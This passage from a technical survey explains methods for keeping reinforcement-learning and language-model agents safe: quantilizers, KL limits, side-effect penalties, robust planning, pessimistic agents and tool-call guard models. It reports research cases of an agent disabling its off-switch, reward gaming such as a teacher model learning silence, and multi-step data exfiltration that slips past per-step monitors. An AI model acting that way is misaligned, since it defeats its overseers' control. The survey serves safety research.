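In the hospital example, the robot would have to set budgets for the two wings before the coin landed, averaging at most 50%. It could choose 100% for the east wing and 0% for the west, or the reverse, but not 100% for both. Every policy that meets the limit therefore remains possible, and the shield can enforce the limit because the budgets are set in advance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly adds safety information to the state, and its shield guarantees the limit during training without ruling out the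 best policy.

Both designs need probabilities that describe how the agent's actions affect safety. The 2025 shield assumes that the designer knows them, while *Robust Shielding* plans for the worst case when they are uncertain. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) instead learns the expected cost of a backup policy from experience. Its bound on the expected total cost holds throughout training, but is looser when the learned estimate is less accurate.

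## Staying close to a trusted policy or to doing nothing

To limit the chance of failure, a supervisor must say what counts as a failure and how likely each action is to cause one. A supervisor who can't do this can instead keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. The trusted behaviour may be a base policy, such as an imitation of human workers, or doing nothing. The limit on how far the agent can depart from it can also apply to each action or to the whole run.

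### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

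No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so for any harm that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the base policy's expected harm.

If hospital staff break equipment in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that imitates them breaks equipment in at most 1 of every 1,000. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on probabilities gets a higher expected score.

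A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. The CVaR of harm at level q, taken under the base policy, is the highest expected harm possible within that limit, so the quantilizer's expected harm cannot exceed it. The two are equal if the score happens to rank the most harmful actions highest.

### Quantilizing each action or the whole plan

Suppose the agent quantilizes each of T actions separately. The probability of a trajectory is a product, with one factor for each action and one for each response of the environment. The environment's factors are the same as under the base policy, and each action's factor is at most 1/q times as large, so

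probability of a trajectory ≤ (1/q)ᵀ × its probability under the base policy.

At q = 0.1 and ten steps, the multiplier is ten billion. Suppose an agent sets ten hourly doses of a drug, imitating nurses whose doses vary independently, and the patient is harmed only if all ten doses are in the highest tenth of what nurses give. When nurses set the doses, this happens once in ten billion courses of treatment. If the score favours larger doses, the quantilizer gives ten such doses every time, even though no single dose is unusual.

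The multiplier stays at 1/q if the total harm is a sum of separate harms, one per action, and no action affects the situations the agent faces later. An example is side effects that depend only on the size of each dose. Treating harm as additive is risky, though, because the agent may find combinations of actions that the designer never considered.

The alternative is to quantilize once, over complete plans. The agent ranks the plans that the base policy might follow by their expected total score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. The multiplier is then 1/q for the whole run, however long it is. A designer can approximate this by drawing N plans from the base policy and carrying out the best one. This makes no plan more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy.

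Staying close to a trusted base policy makes an agent much less useful. Suppose the agent has to choose 100 numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base policy chooses them at random.

| What the agent picks from | Average score | Largest multiplier on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50 | 1 |
| Best 10% of complete lists | 55 | 10 |
| Best 0.1% of complete lists | 60 | 1,000 |
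| Best 10% for each number | 95 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The loss is this large because all 100 choices matter equally and the base policy almost never gets most of them right at once. If only one of the numbers counted towards the score, the best 10% of lists would average 0.95 on it, the same as quantilizing that number alone. Limits on the whole run therefore reduce performance least in tasks where the outcome depends mostly on a few decisions.

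Markov decision processes allow a version between these two. It assumes that harm comes from an unknown penalty on each state the agent visits. The worst such penalty falls entirely on the state with the largest ratio of its share of the agent's time to its share under the base policy. The planner therefore maximises the reward minus a constant times this ratio. An optimal policy needs only the current state and the time, and the planner can find one in polynomial time. But the protection depends on what the states record. In the drug example, a penalty on states would capture the danger if each state included the number of high doses so far, but not if it included only the hour and the latest dose.

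### What the guarantee assumes about harm

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. The demonstrations are adequate if the hidden part lowers the demonstrators' true value by at most k on average. If the hidden part can only lower the true value, a quantilizer's true value is at least its expected score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

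The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits. If half of the demonstrators' actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden cost of 100, the average hidden cost is zero, so k is zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may keep only the costly half and lose 100 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising the score, depending on the numbers, never from anything in between.

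Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, treating each complete policy as one action. One was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated leg hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the guarantee applied.

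*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further objections. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, or how anyone would estimate its expected harm. Lowering q seems to improve performance until something fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no reason to make its successors quantilizers. A related worry is that a quantilizer might build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that this would be bizarre under the base policy, so the quantilizer would rarely do it. This is a good answer for a single choice, but if building a maximiser takes six steps, each in the top tenth of ordinary actions, an agent that quantilizes step by step can make the whole sequence a million times as likely as it is under the base policy.

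### Limits on KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy P from a base policy B is

KL(P‖B) = the average, over what P does, of log(P's probability / B's probability).

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the agent ever does something the base policy never would.

The KL divergence between two policies over a whole trajectory is the expected sum of their divergences at each step, a result called the chain rule. It holds because the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio for the trajectory, and the logarithm turns the product of the remaining ratios into a sum. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses a similar sum for agents that trade reward against divergence. In that setting, a policy falls short of the best trade-off by a constant times the expected sum of its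 per-step divergences from the policy that achieves it.

Nats are logarithmic units, so adding them across steps corresponds to multiplying the quantilizer's factors. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 diverges by up to log 10, or 2.3 nats, at each step. Over ten steps, this adds up to as much as 23 nats, the logarithm of ten billion.

Suppose a supervisor allows 0.01 nats per step, so that 1,000 steps make 10 nats. How likely could an event become if the base policy causes it in one run in a million? If its new probability is x, the divergence is at least

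x log(x / 0.000001) + (1 − x) log((1 − x) / 0.999999).

At x = 0.76 this comes to about 9.95 nats, so a limit of 10 doesn't exclude raising the chance to 76%.

| Steps at 0.01 nats each | Total in nats | Highest chance the total allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 76% |
| 1,400 | 14 | 100% |

A quantilizer with a multiplier of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for the whole run could raise the probability of the same event to at most 2.2%. The quantilizer caps the ratio of every trajectory's probability to its probability under the trusted policy, whereas a limit on KL divergence constrains only the average logarithm of that ratio, so a few trajectories can become far more likely.

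Whether an agent can raise the event's probability to 76% depends on how the nats may be distributed across steps. If the event is a single action at a single step, a strict cap of 0.01 nats on that step limits the probability to 0.16%, while an agent with 10 nats for the whole run could use them all there. The stepwise cap therefore protects better against harm that happens in one step, but it is much weaker against harm that builds up. Suppose a vehicle's steering errors are independent and normally distributed, and it crashes if the sum of 1,000 errors exceeds 4.75 standard deviations of that sum, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Biasing every error by 14% of its own standard deviation would use 0.01 nats per step and raise the chance of a crash to 39%.

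### When the base policy is only an imitation

Language model developers commonly use reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from a base model, which has learned to predict human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked whether a policy that stays close to such an imitation of humans must also stay close to the humans themselves.

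Keeping an agent close to a good imitation of humans doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the humans themselves. Suppose humans never take some action, and both the imitation and the agent take it 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitation is zero and the humans' divergence from the imitation is about 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the humans and gives each an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits. Every model has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour from then on. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both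 models predict the same things until then. So when the event occurs, the imitator must assign a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the humans suddenly becoming reward maximisers.

An agent that actually switches at that moment therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 0.69Δ nats over the rest of its run. With Δ = 100, the total divergence is at most 69 nats whether the agent then runs for ten steps or ten million, so the average per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet happened more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

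No real system is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), over which the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

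When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After those, the original model was also likely to continue with silence, so further empty replies added almost none. The agent allowed 10 nats learned the same behavior only partly. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

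Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often and the 20-nat agent more often, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total instead of the average per token.

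The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and well rewarded, but unlike the theorem's policies, it wasn't simple because it maximised reward. The harm was also mild. The experiment does show that a short, unlikely opening can move a predictive model into a pattern that it then continues by itself.

A different measure of distance wouldn't obviously help. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give the same event. A limit of 10% would let any event become 10 percentage points more likely, even one that the base policy never causes. They prove that under such a limit the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the humans.

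Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitation instead. The new imitation would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans gives it, and ask for help with the remaining probability. (The next section discusses pessimistic agents of this kind.) Staying close to this imitation guarantees staying at least as close to the humans, but nobody had a practical way to build one. Cohen and colleagues concede that any limit strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour may hold back a system more capable than people. They aim for results that are "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

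### Penalties for side effects

Without a trusted policy, a designer can compare the agent's actions with doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the reward at each step for the difference between the present state and a baseline state. They measure this difference by how much harder other states are to reach, on average, from the present state than from the baseline state. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) instead measure how much the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals has increased or decreased. They found that five randomly chosen goals were enough.

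The choice of baseline decides what the penalty counts.

| Baseline | What the penalty counts | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Every change since the start, whoever caused it | To stop other people changing things |
| The state if the agent had never acted | All the agent's effects so far, charged again at every step | To undo even the result it was meant to achieve |
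| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | The effect of that action, charged once | None to undo or limit what has built up |

Krakovna and colleagues show the first two problems in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In the other, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, it included a broken vase, so under most versions of the penalty the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Resetting the baseline at every step removed both problems.

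But resetting the baseline can also let small effects accumulate. Suppose a hospital robot makes 100 trips and can use up one of 100 spare batteries on each trip, gaining 0.05 each time. Each battery it uses puts about 1% of the store's possible states out of reach for good, for a penalty of 0.01. If the baseline resets, the robot is penalized only once per battery, so it uses all 100. If the baseline is fixed, the penalty for each battery applies again on every remaining trip, so a battery used on the first trip brings a total penalty of 1.00. The robot then gains only by using batteries on the last four trips.

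The fixed baseline protects the store, but how strictly depends on how many trips remain. A designer could instead keep the resetting baseline and cap the sum of the penalties. A cap of 0.20 would allow 20 batteries. If only the agent's actions cause changes, the total change can't exceed the sum of the changes at each step, so this cap limits the effect of the whole run, much as a running budget limits the total chance of failure.

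The sum can miss effects that take time to appear. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The penalty is based on the agent's ability to stay switched on, which is valued at 250 if it disables the switch at once and 249 if it does nothing, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. Disabling the switch at the first step therefore incurs a penalty of 1, while waiting until the second would incur a penalty of about 250. In their tests, an agent with this simple penalty did disable the switch.

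Their remedy compares the outcome of taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps with the outcome of doing nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues add up such differences over all later steps. Both methods need a model of the environment, and both assume that doing nothing is harmless. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

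Too large a penalty stops the agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned 1 but ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. The penalty for losing that ability was λ, which made finishing worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight on the penalty and lowering it until the agent does its task.

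In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically for language-model agents, raising it after each violation and lowering it after safe actions. Their guarantee covers the long-run average rate of violations. At a target of 1%, an agent could still commit about 100 violations in 10,000 actions, and one of them could cause most of the damage.

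## Worst-case assumptions made once or renewed at every step

Many of the methods described so far need the probability of every outcome, which designers usually have to estimate from limited data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates. Robust planning replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible models and picks the policy that does best under the worst model in the set. The designer still has to decide whether one worst model holds for the whole trajectory or the worst case can change at every step.

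### A coin that stays the same and a coin that can change

Suppose an agent guesses 100 coin tosses and loses one point for each wrong guess. The chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent doesn't know which. If the bias stays fixed, the agent can learn it. By always guessing the side that has come up more often so far, it makes about 42 wrong guesses on average, compared with 40 if it had known the bias from the start.

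If the bias can change at every toss, past tosses don't help predict the next one. The agent can then do no better than guess at random, which gives 50 wrong guesses. If the bias can also depend on the guess the agent has just made, the worst case is 60 wrong guesses.

| What the worst coin may do | Expected wrong guesses in 100 |
|---|---|
| Keep one bias, either 0.4 or 0.6 | about 42 |
| Keep one bias, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 |
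| Change its bias before each guess | 50 |
| Change its bias after each guess | 60 |

In the second row, the worst coin is a fair one, so there is nothing to learn. Grand-Clément (2026) proves a general version of this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the set of models is rectangular (the worst case in each state can be chosen independently of the others) and convex (the set contains every mixture of its models), then a fixed worst model is as bad as one that changes at every step, and the best policy need not depend on the past.

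For other sets, a changing worst case can be far more severe than a fixed one, even if the agent has no decisions to make. Suppose the agent suffers a loss only if every toss differs from the one before. With ten tosses and a fixed bias, the chance of this is 0.16%. If the bias can change, the worst coin favours tails after heads and heads after tails, which raises the chance to 1.0%. With 50 tosses, the loss is about 21,000 times as likely with the changing bias as with the fixed one.

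### The robust Bellman equation

Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to plan backward when the worst case can change. In terms of losses, the rule is

Vₜ(state) = min over actions of max over P of E_P[loss at step t + Vₜ₊₁(next state)],

where P ranges over the plausible probabilities for that state and action. The largest expected loss over a set of distributions is a coherent risk measure, so this is the same backward calculation as for nested risk. Alexander Shapiro (2014) starts from this connection and defines a rectangular set as one that lets the planner break the problem into steps in this way.

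The equation takes the worst P separately for each state, so it can't account for links between states. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the correct worst case for all possible rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular, apart from models that are mixtures of others. If the set isn't rectangular, the equation in effect uses the larger rectangular set described in the section on nested risk.

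Without rectangularity, even computing how badly a single policy might do can be NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent has no choices and earns a reward whenever it returns to its starting point. In the worst model, the agent takes as long as possible to return. Finding that model can require finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem.

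In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) assumed that a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, so the worst case can't be chosen separately for each state. But Grand-Clément's later notes show that if rewards don't depend on the next state and the factors vary independently, the worst case is the same as for the enlarged rectangular set, so the links between states make planning no less cautious. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can still be NP-hard.

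### Limiting how often the world can deviate

Suppose a robot's route has ten lifts, each of which takes 3 minutes on average when it works and 30 when it is faulty. A rectangular set that allows any lift to be faulty also allows all ten to be faulty at once, so the worst case is 300 minutes. If the engineers know that at most one is faulty, the worst case is 57 minutes.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, build this kind of knowledge into the planning problem. They allow the world to deviate from the estimated model at most D times. The planner keeps track of d, the number of deviations still available, and works backward with the rule

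Vₜ(state, d) = min over actions of the larger of

- E[loss + Vₜ₊₁(next state, d)] under the estimated model, and
- max over P of E_P[loss + Vₜ₊₁(next state, d − 1)], if d is at least 1.

This approach gives an imaginary opponent a risk budget and lets it decide when things go wrong. The calculation takes roughly D times as long as ordinary robust planning.

The rule above still lets the opponent choose the deviations during the run. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two wings, each with one lift, and exactly one of the two lifts is faulty. If the fault is fixed in advance, the expected delay is (3 + 30) / 2 = 16.5 minutes. The rule gives 30 minutes because it lets the fault appear in whichever wing the robot enters. Mannor and colleagues also study the version with faults fixed in advance and prove that it is NP-hard unless only the rewards are uncertain.

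They choose D by assuming that deviations at different steps are independent. If each step has a 2% chance of a deviation, their bound gives, with 99% confidence, at most 8 deviations in 100 steps and at most 244 in 10,000. The opponent can therefore spoil only 2.4% of the steps in the longer run, whereas a rectangular set would let it spoil all of them. This lower limit depends on independence, which would not hold if a power cut could make every lift fail at once.

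Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that ordered stock every day for 100 days. On most days about ten customers came, but occasionally there was a rush of 20. When D, the number of rushes the shop planned for, was close to the expected number, the shop did about as well as one that knew how likely a rush was. The shop did worse when it planned for no rushes or for a rush every day.

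The agent can count deviations only if it can tell when one has occurred. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot who can see a storm. But Grand-Clément notes that an agent usually sees only what happened next, and an unlucky result under the estimated model can look just like a deviation. Grand-Clément also describes a generalisation, k-rectangular sets, in which the past can leave at most k sets of possibilities for the rest of the run. The planner then needs at most k copies of each state, but k can be very large, and the method covers only runs of limited length.

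### The case for rectangular beliefs

Economists arrived at rectangular sets by asking how a rational person should act when the probabilities are unknown, which they call ambiguity. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider consider a person who judges every option by its worst expected value over a set of distributions. They require that the person never want to abandon an earlier plan, and that the person's choices not depend on branches that can no longer be reached. They prove that the person can meet both requirements only if the set is rectangular and the person updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

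An urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 illustrates the drawback of this. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. If a ball drawn from the urn is green, the agent wins a prize. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball isn't green and then bets on red or blue for the same prize.

| Plan | Worst chance at the start | Worst chance after "not green" | Worst chance at the start, rectangular set |
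|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on blue | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, planning to bet on blue is better, because exactly 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green. Once the agent learns the ball is not green, the worst case for blue is that the urn has no blue balls, so the agent switches to red. The rectangular set keeps the agent consistent by making it prefer red from the start, but the agent then gives up a known 2/3 chance of winning for a plan that might have only a 1/3 chance.

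The rectangular set gives this result because it includes distributions that contradict what the agent knows. For example, it combines the highest chance of "not green", which requires 60 blue balls, with the highest chance of red after "not green", which requires no blue balls. Across the set, the chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows it is 1/3. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains the same feature statistically, noting that a rectangular set lets the starting beliefs an agent updates from vary with the data it sees.

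The extra distributions also depend on what the agent expects to learn. If nobody were going to announce whether the ball was green, the chance of red would stay at 1/3. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) similarly gives an example in which expecting information can increase the ambiguity a person perceives.

Epstein and Schneider distinguish the distributions a person thinks possible from the set that describes how the person ranks options. The second set can include extra distributions that the person doesn't think possible. This is a fair defence of the theory as a description of preferences, but it is less useful to a designer who wants a limit to reflect what could really happen. Rectangular sets suit that purpose best when the unknowns at different steps are unrelated, as with lifts from different makers.

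Rectangular beliefs also can't guarantee that people stick to their plans when several people are involved. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) constructs a game in which players may still deviate from their plans even when their beliefs about each other's strategies must be rectangular.

### Keeping the original beliefs

An agent can keep the original set and still follow its plan if it is allowed to consider branches it did not reach. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a rule for doing this in 2007. After receiving information, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, chosen so that its original plan remains optimal.

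In the urn example, the agent planned to bet on blue. After learning that the ball wasn't green, it could discard every distribution with fewer than 30 blue balls. The lowest possible chance is then 1/2 for blue and 1/3 for red, so it bets on blue as planned. If a green ball had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red and would have no reason to discard these distributions. Its bet therefore depends on what a green ball would have paid, even though it knows the ball isn't green.

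Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, achieves the same consistency without discarding anything. For each distribution, the agent records the probability of the observations so far and the expected value from branches it did not reach. With b blue balls, the agent still counts the (60 − b)/90 chance that the ball would have been green. Betting on blue adds b/90, for a total of 2/3 whatever b is. Betting on red adds 30/90, for a total that can be as low as 1/3, when b is 60. The agent bets on blue because it is using the same calculation as at the start.

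Both approaches preserve a trajectory-level judgement, but the agent's choice then depends on branches it can no longer reach, as with the agents discussed earlier that commit to a CVaR threshold.

### Pessimism when learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out actions to check its estimates. If it uses those estimates unadjusted, it tends to pick actions that look good only because the data on them are sparse. Pessimism counteracts this by assuming that actions with little data are worse than they look. The agent can apply this assumption to each state and action or only to the total reward expected from the start.

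Suppose a robot's route has 100 corridors, and the estimate of each corridor's average delay has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes. If the planner adds a margin to each corridor large enough to be 95% confident that all 100 true averages fall within their margins, the route grows by 33 minutes. If it instead takes the worst combination of errors from a joint 95% confidence region, which limits the sum of their squares, the route grows by 11 minutes. A 95% upper bound on just the route's total adds 1.6 minutes. But that bound applies to a single route chosen before looking at the data. A planner comparing many routes needs a larger margin, because it may pick one whose errors happen to make it look short.

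Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty at every state and action and then plan backward. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

2 × the sum over steps of the average penalty along the best policy's trajectories.

The data therefore only need to cover what a good policy would do. For models that are linear in d features, with K recorded trajectories that cover those features well, the bound is roughly d^1.5 × T² / √K, ignoring logarithms. One factor of T comes from adding up T penalties. The other appears because each penalty must cover errors in the predicted value of the remaining run, which can be as large as T.

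*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tengyang Xie and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism only at the starting state. For each policy, the method takes all the value functions that fit the recorded steps well enough and finds the one with the lowest value at the starting state. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Because a value function has to fit the data as a whole, it can have the worst-case value at every state only if the data allow all those values together.

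The bound is roughly √(C × log N / n) / (1 − γ)², where n is the number of recorded steps, N the number of candidate functions and policies, and C a measure of how poorly the data cover the policy used for comparison. The class of functions must also be rich enough to represent the relevant values. This bound is also quadratic in the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), but for linear models with finitely many actions, the method needs about d times less data, where d is the number of features. However, the method is hard to compute in general because it has to find a worst-case value function for every policy.

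Later work showed that the sum of the penalties at each step doesn't have to scale with T². *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gen Li and colleagues, 2024) bases each penalty on how much the value of the next state varies. With N records of each relevant state and action, the penalty is roughly √(varianceₜ / N). Along a trajectory, these variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most T². Their T square roots therefore add up to at most T^1.5, so the shortfall is about T^1.5 / √N instead of T² / √N. The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy then grows with T³ instead of T⁴. When the states can be listed in a table, no method can improve on this in general, so stepwise pessimism with well-chosen penalties loses nothing.

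In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ching-An Cheng and colleagues developed a more practical way to apply pessimism at the start. Their agent considers the worst plausible difference between its own value and that of the policy that produced the data. With enough data, it does at least as well as that policy across a wide range of pessimism strengths.

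### A pessimistic agent with a lifetime guarantee

An agent that learns while acting faces a harder problem, because it may meet dangers nobody has recorded. Robust planning assumes that transition probabilities are roughly known everywhere. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that estimating these probabilities would require someone to have observed every failure the agent is supposed to avoid. They propose an idealised agent that can ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose its action.

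The agent starts with a large collection of world models, gives each a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

1. It lists the models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds β, for example 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected future reward under the worst model on the list.
3. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn.
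4. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The agent makes a new list at every step, but each time it assumes that a single worst model will hold for the rest of the run.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of accident. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

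(1 − β) / w,

where w is the starting weight of a certain alternative model. This model matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. The bound also covers the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't grow with the number of steps, unlike the bounds that add up a chance of failure for every action.

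As with the imitator in the previous section, data from before the event can't change the ratio of the alternative model's weight to the true model's, so the alternative stays on the list as long as the true model keeps enough weight. While it is on the list, any policy that causes the event at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

The true model could lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that its weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. By the same rule, a gambler playing fair games has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by c. This bound covers all steps together, so the proof can avoid adding up a separate risk for each.

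Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the agent's probability of asking for help falls towards zero. As β approaches 1, it becomes increasingly certain that the agent will never take an action the mentor would never take.

These results need strong assumptions. The true world and the mentor's policy must both be among the models the agent considers, and the actual rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. The agent's models must also be complex enough to detect the event. Even then, β may have to be very close to 1. If the alternative model starts with a weight of 1 in 100,000, keeping the lifetime risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. The designer also can't calculate the right β for an event that nobody has thought of.

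The agent also cannot be computed except for very simple collections of models, and there is no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor. Its protection against an event ends once that event has happened, even if the mentor caused it. The guarantee covers only the action that completes an event, so the agent could still bring a gradual change close to a dangerous point, where an ordinary action by the mentor would complete it.

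Cohen and Hutter give an example of gradual change. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much reward as tails. The agent's long-run share of heads is above one half for every value of β. The mentor might have made any one of the agent's choices, but an observer with a long enough record could tell that the mentor was no longer choosing every action.

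## Long-running AI agents: checking actions and checking trajectories

Nobody can build the pessimistic agent of the previous section, or list every outcome and its probability for a language model that works with email, files and web services. Developers of language-model agents therefore rely on guards. A guard is usually a second model trained on examples to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, send a message or change a file. A guard can check each call before it runs, or check the record of the whole run.

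### Checking each action before it runs

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small guard model that reads the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the run so far and the proposed tool call. It labels the call safe or unsafe and names the type of risk. Its training examples include synthetic runs that share a history up to a risky step and then diverge, so the guard has to classify an action based on its context instead of treating certain tools as dangerous.

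StepGuard gave the right label 95.7% of the time on one set of recorded actions and 73.8% of the time on another. In a comparison of training methods, the final version caught 86% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 22% of safe ones.

Zheng and colleagues also attached the guard to a working agent. In AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, the share of successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. In AgentDyn, the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. In AgentHarm, which includes harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, the largest drop of the three tests.

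The AgentDojo tasks were short, with about four checked calls each. Zheng and colleagues say their tests did not cover longer workflows.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, argue that a guard should also track how risk develops. They describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. DreamGuard condenses the run so far into a fixed-size state and predicts how the proposed call would change it. From this it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. It blocks the call if the immediate score is high, puts it on hold if the combined score is high, and otherwise lets it go ahead. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

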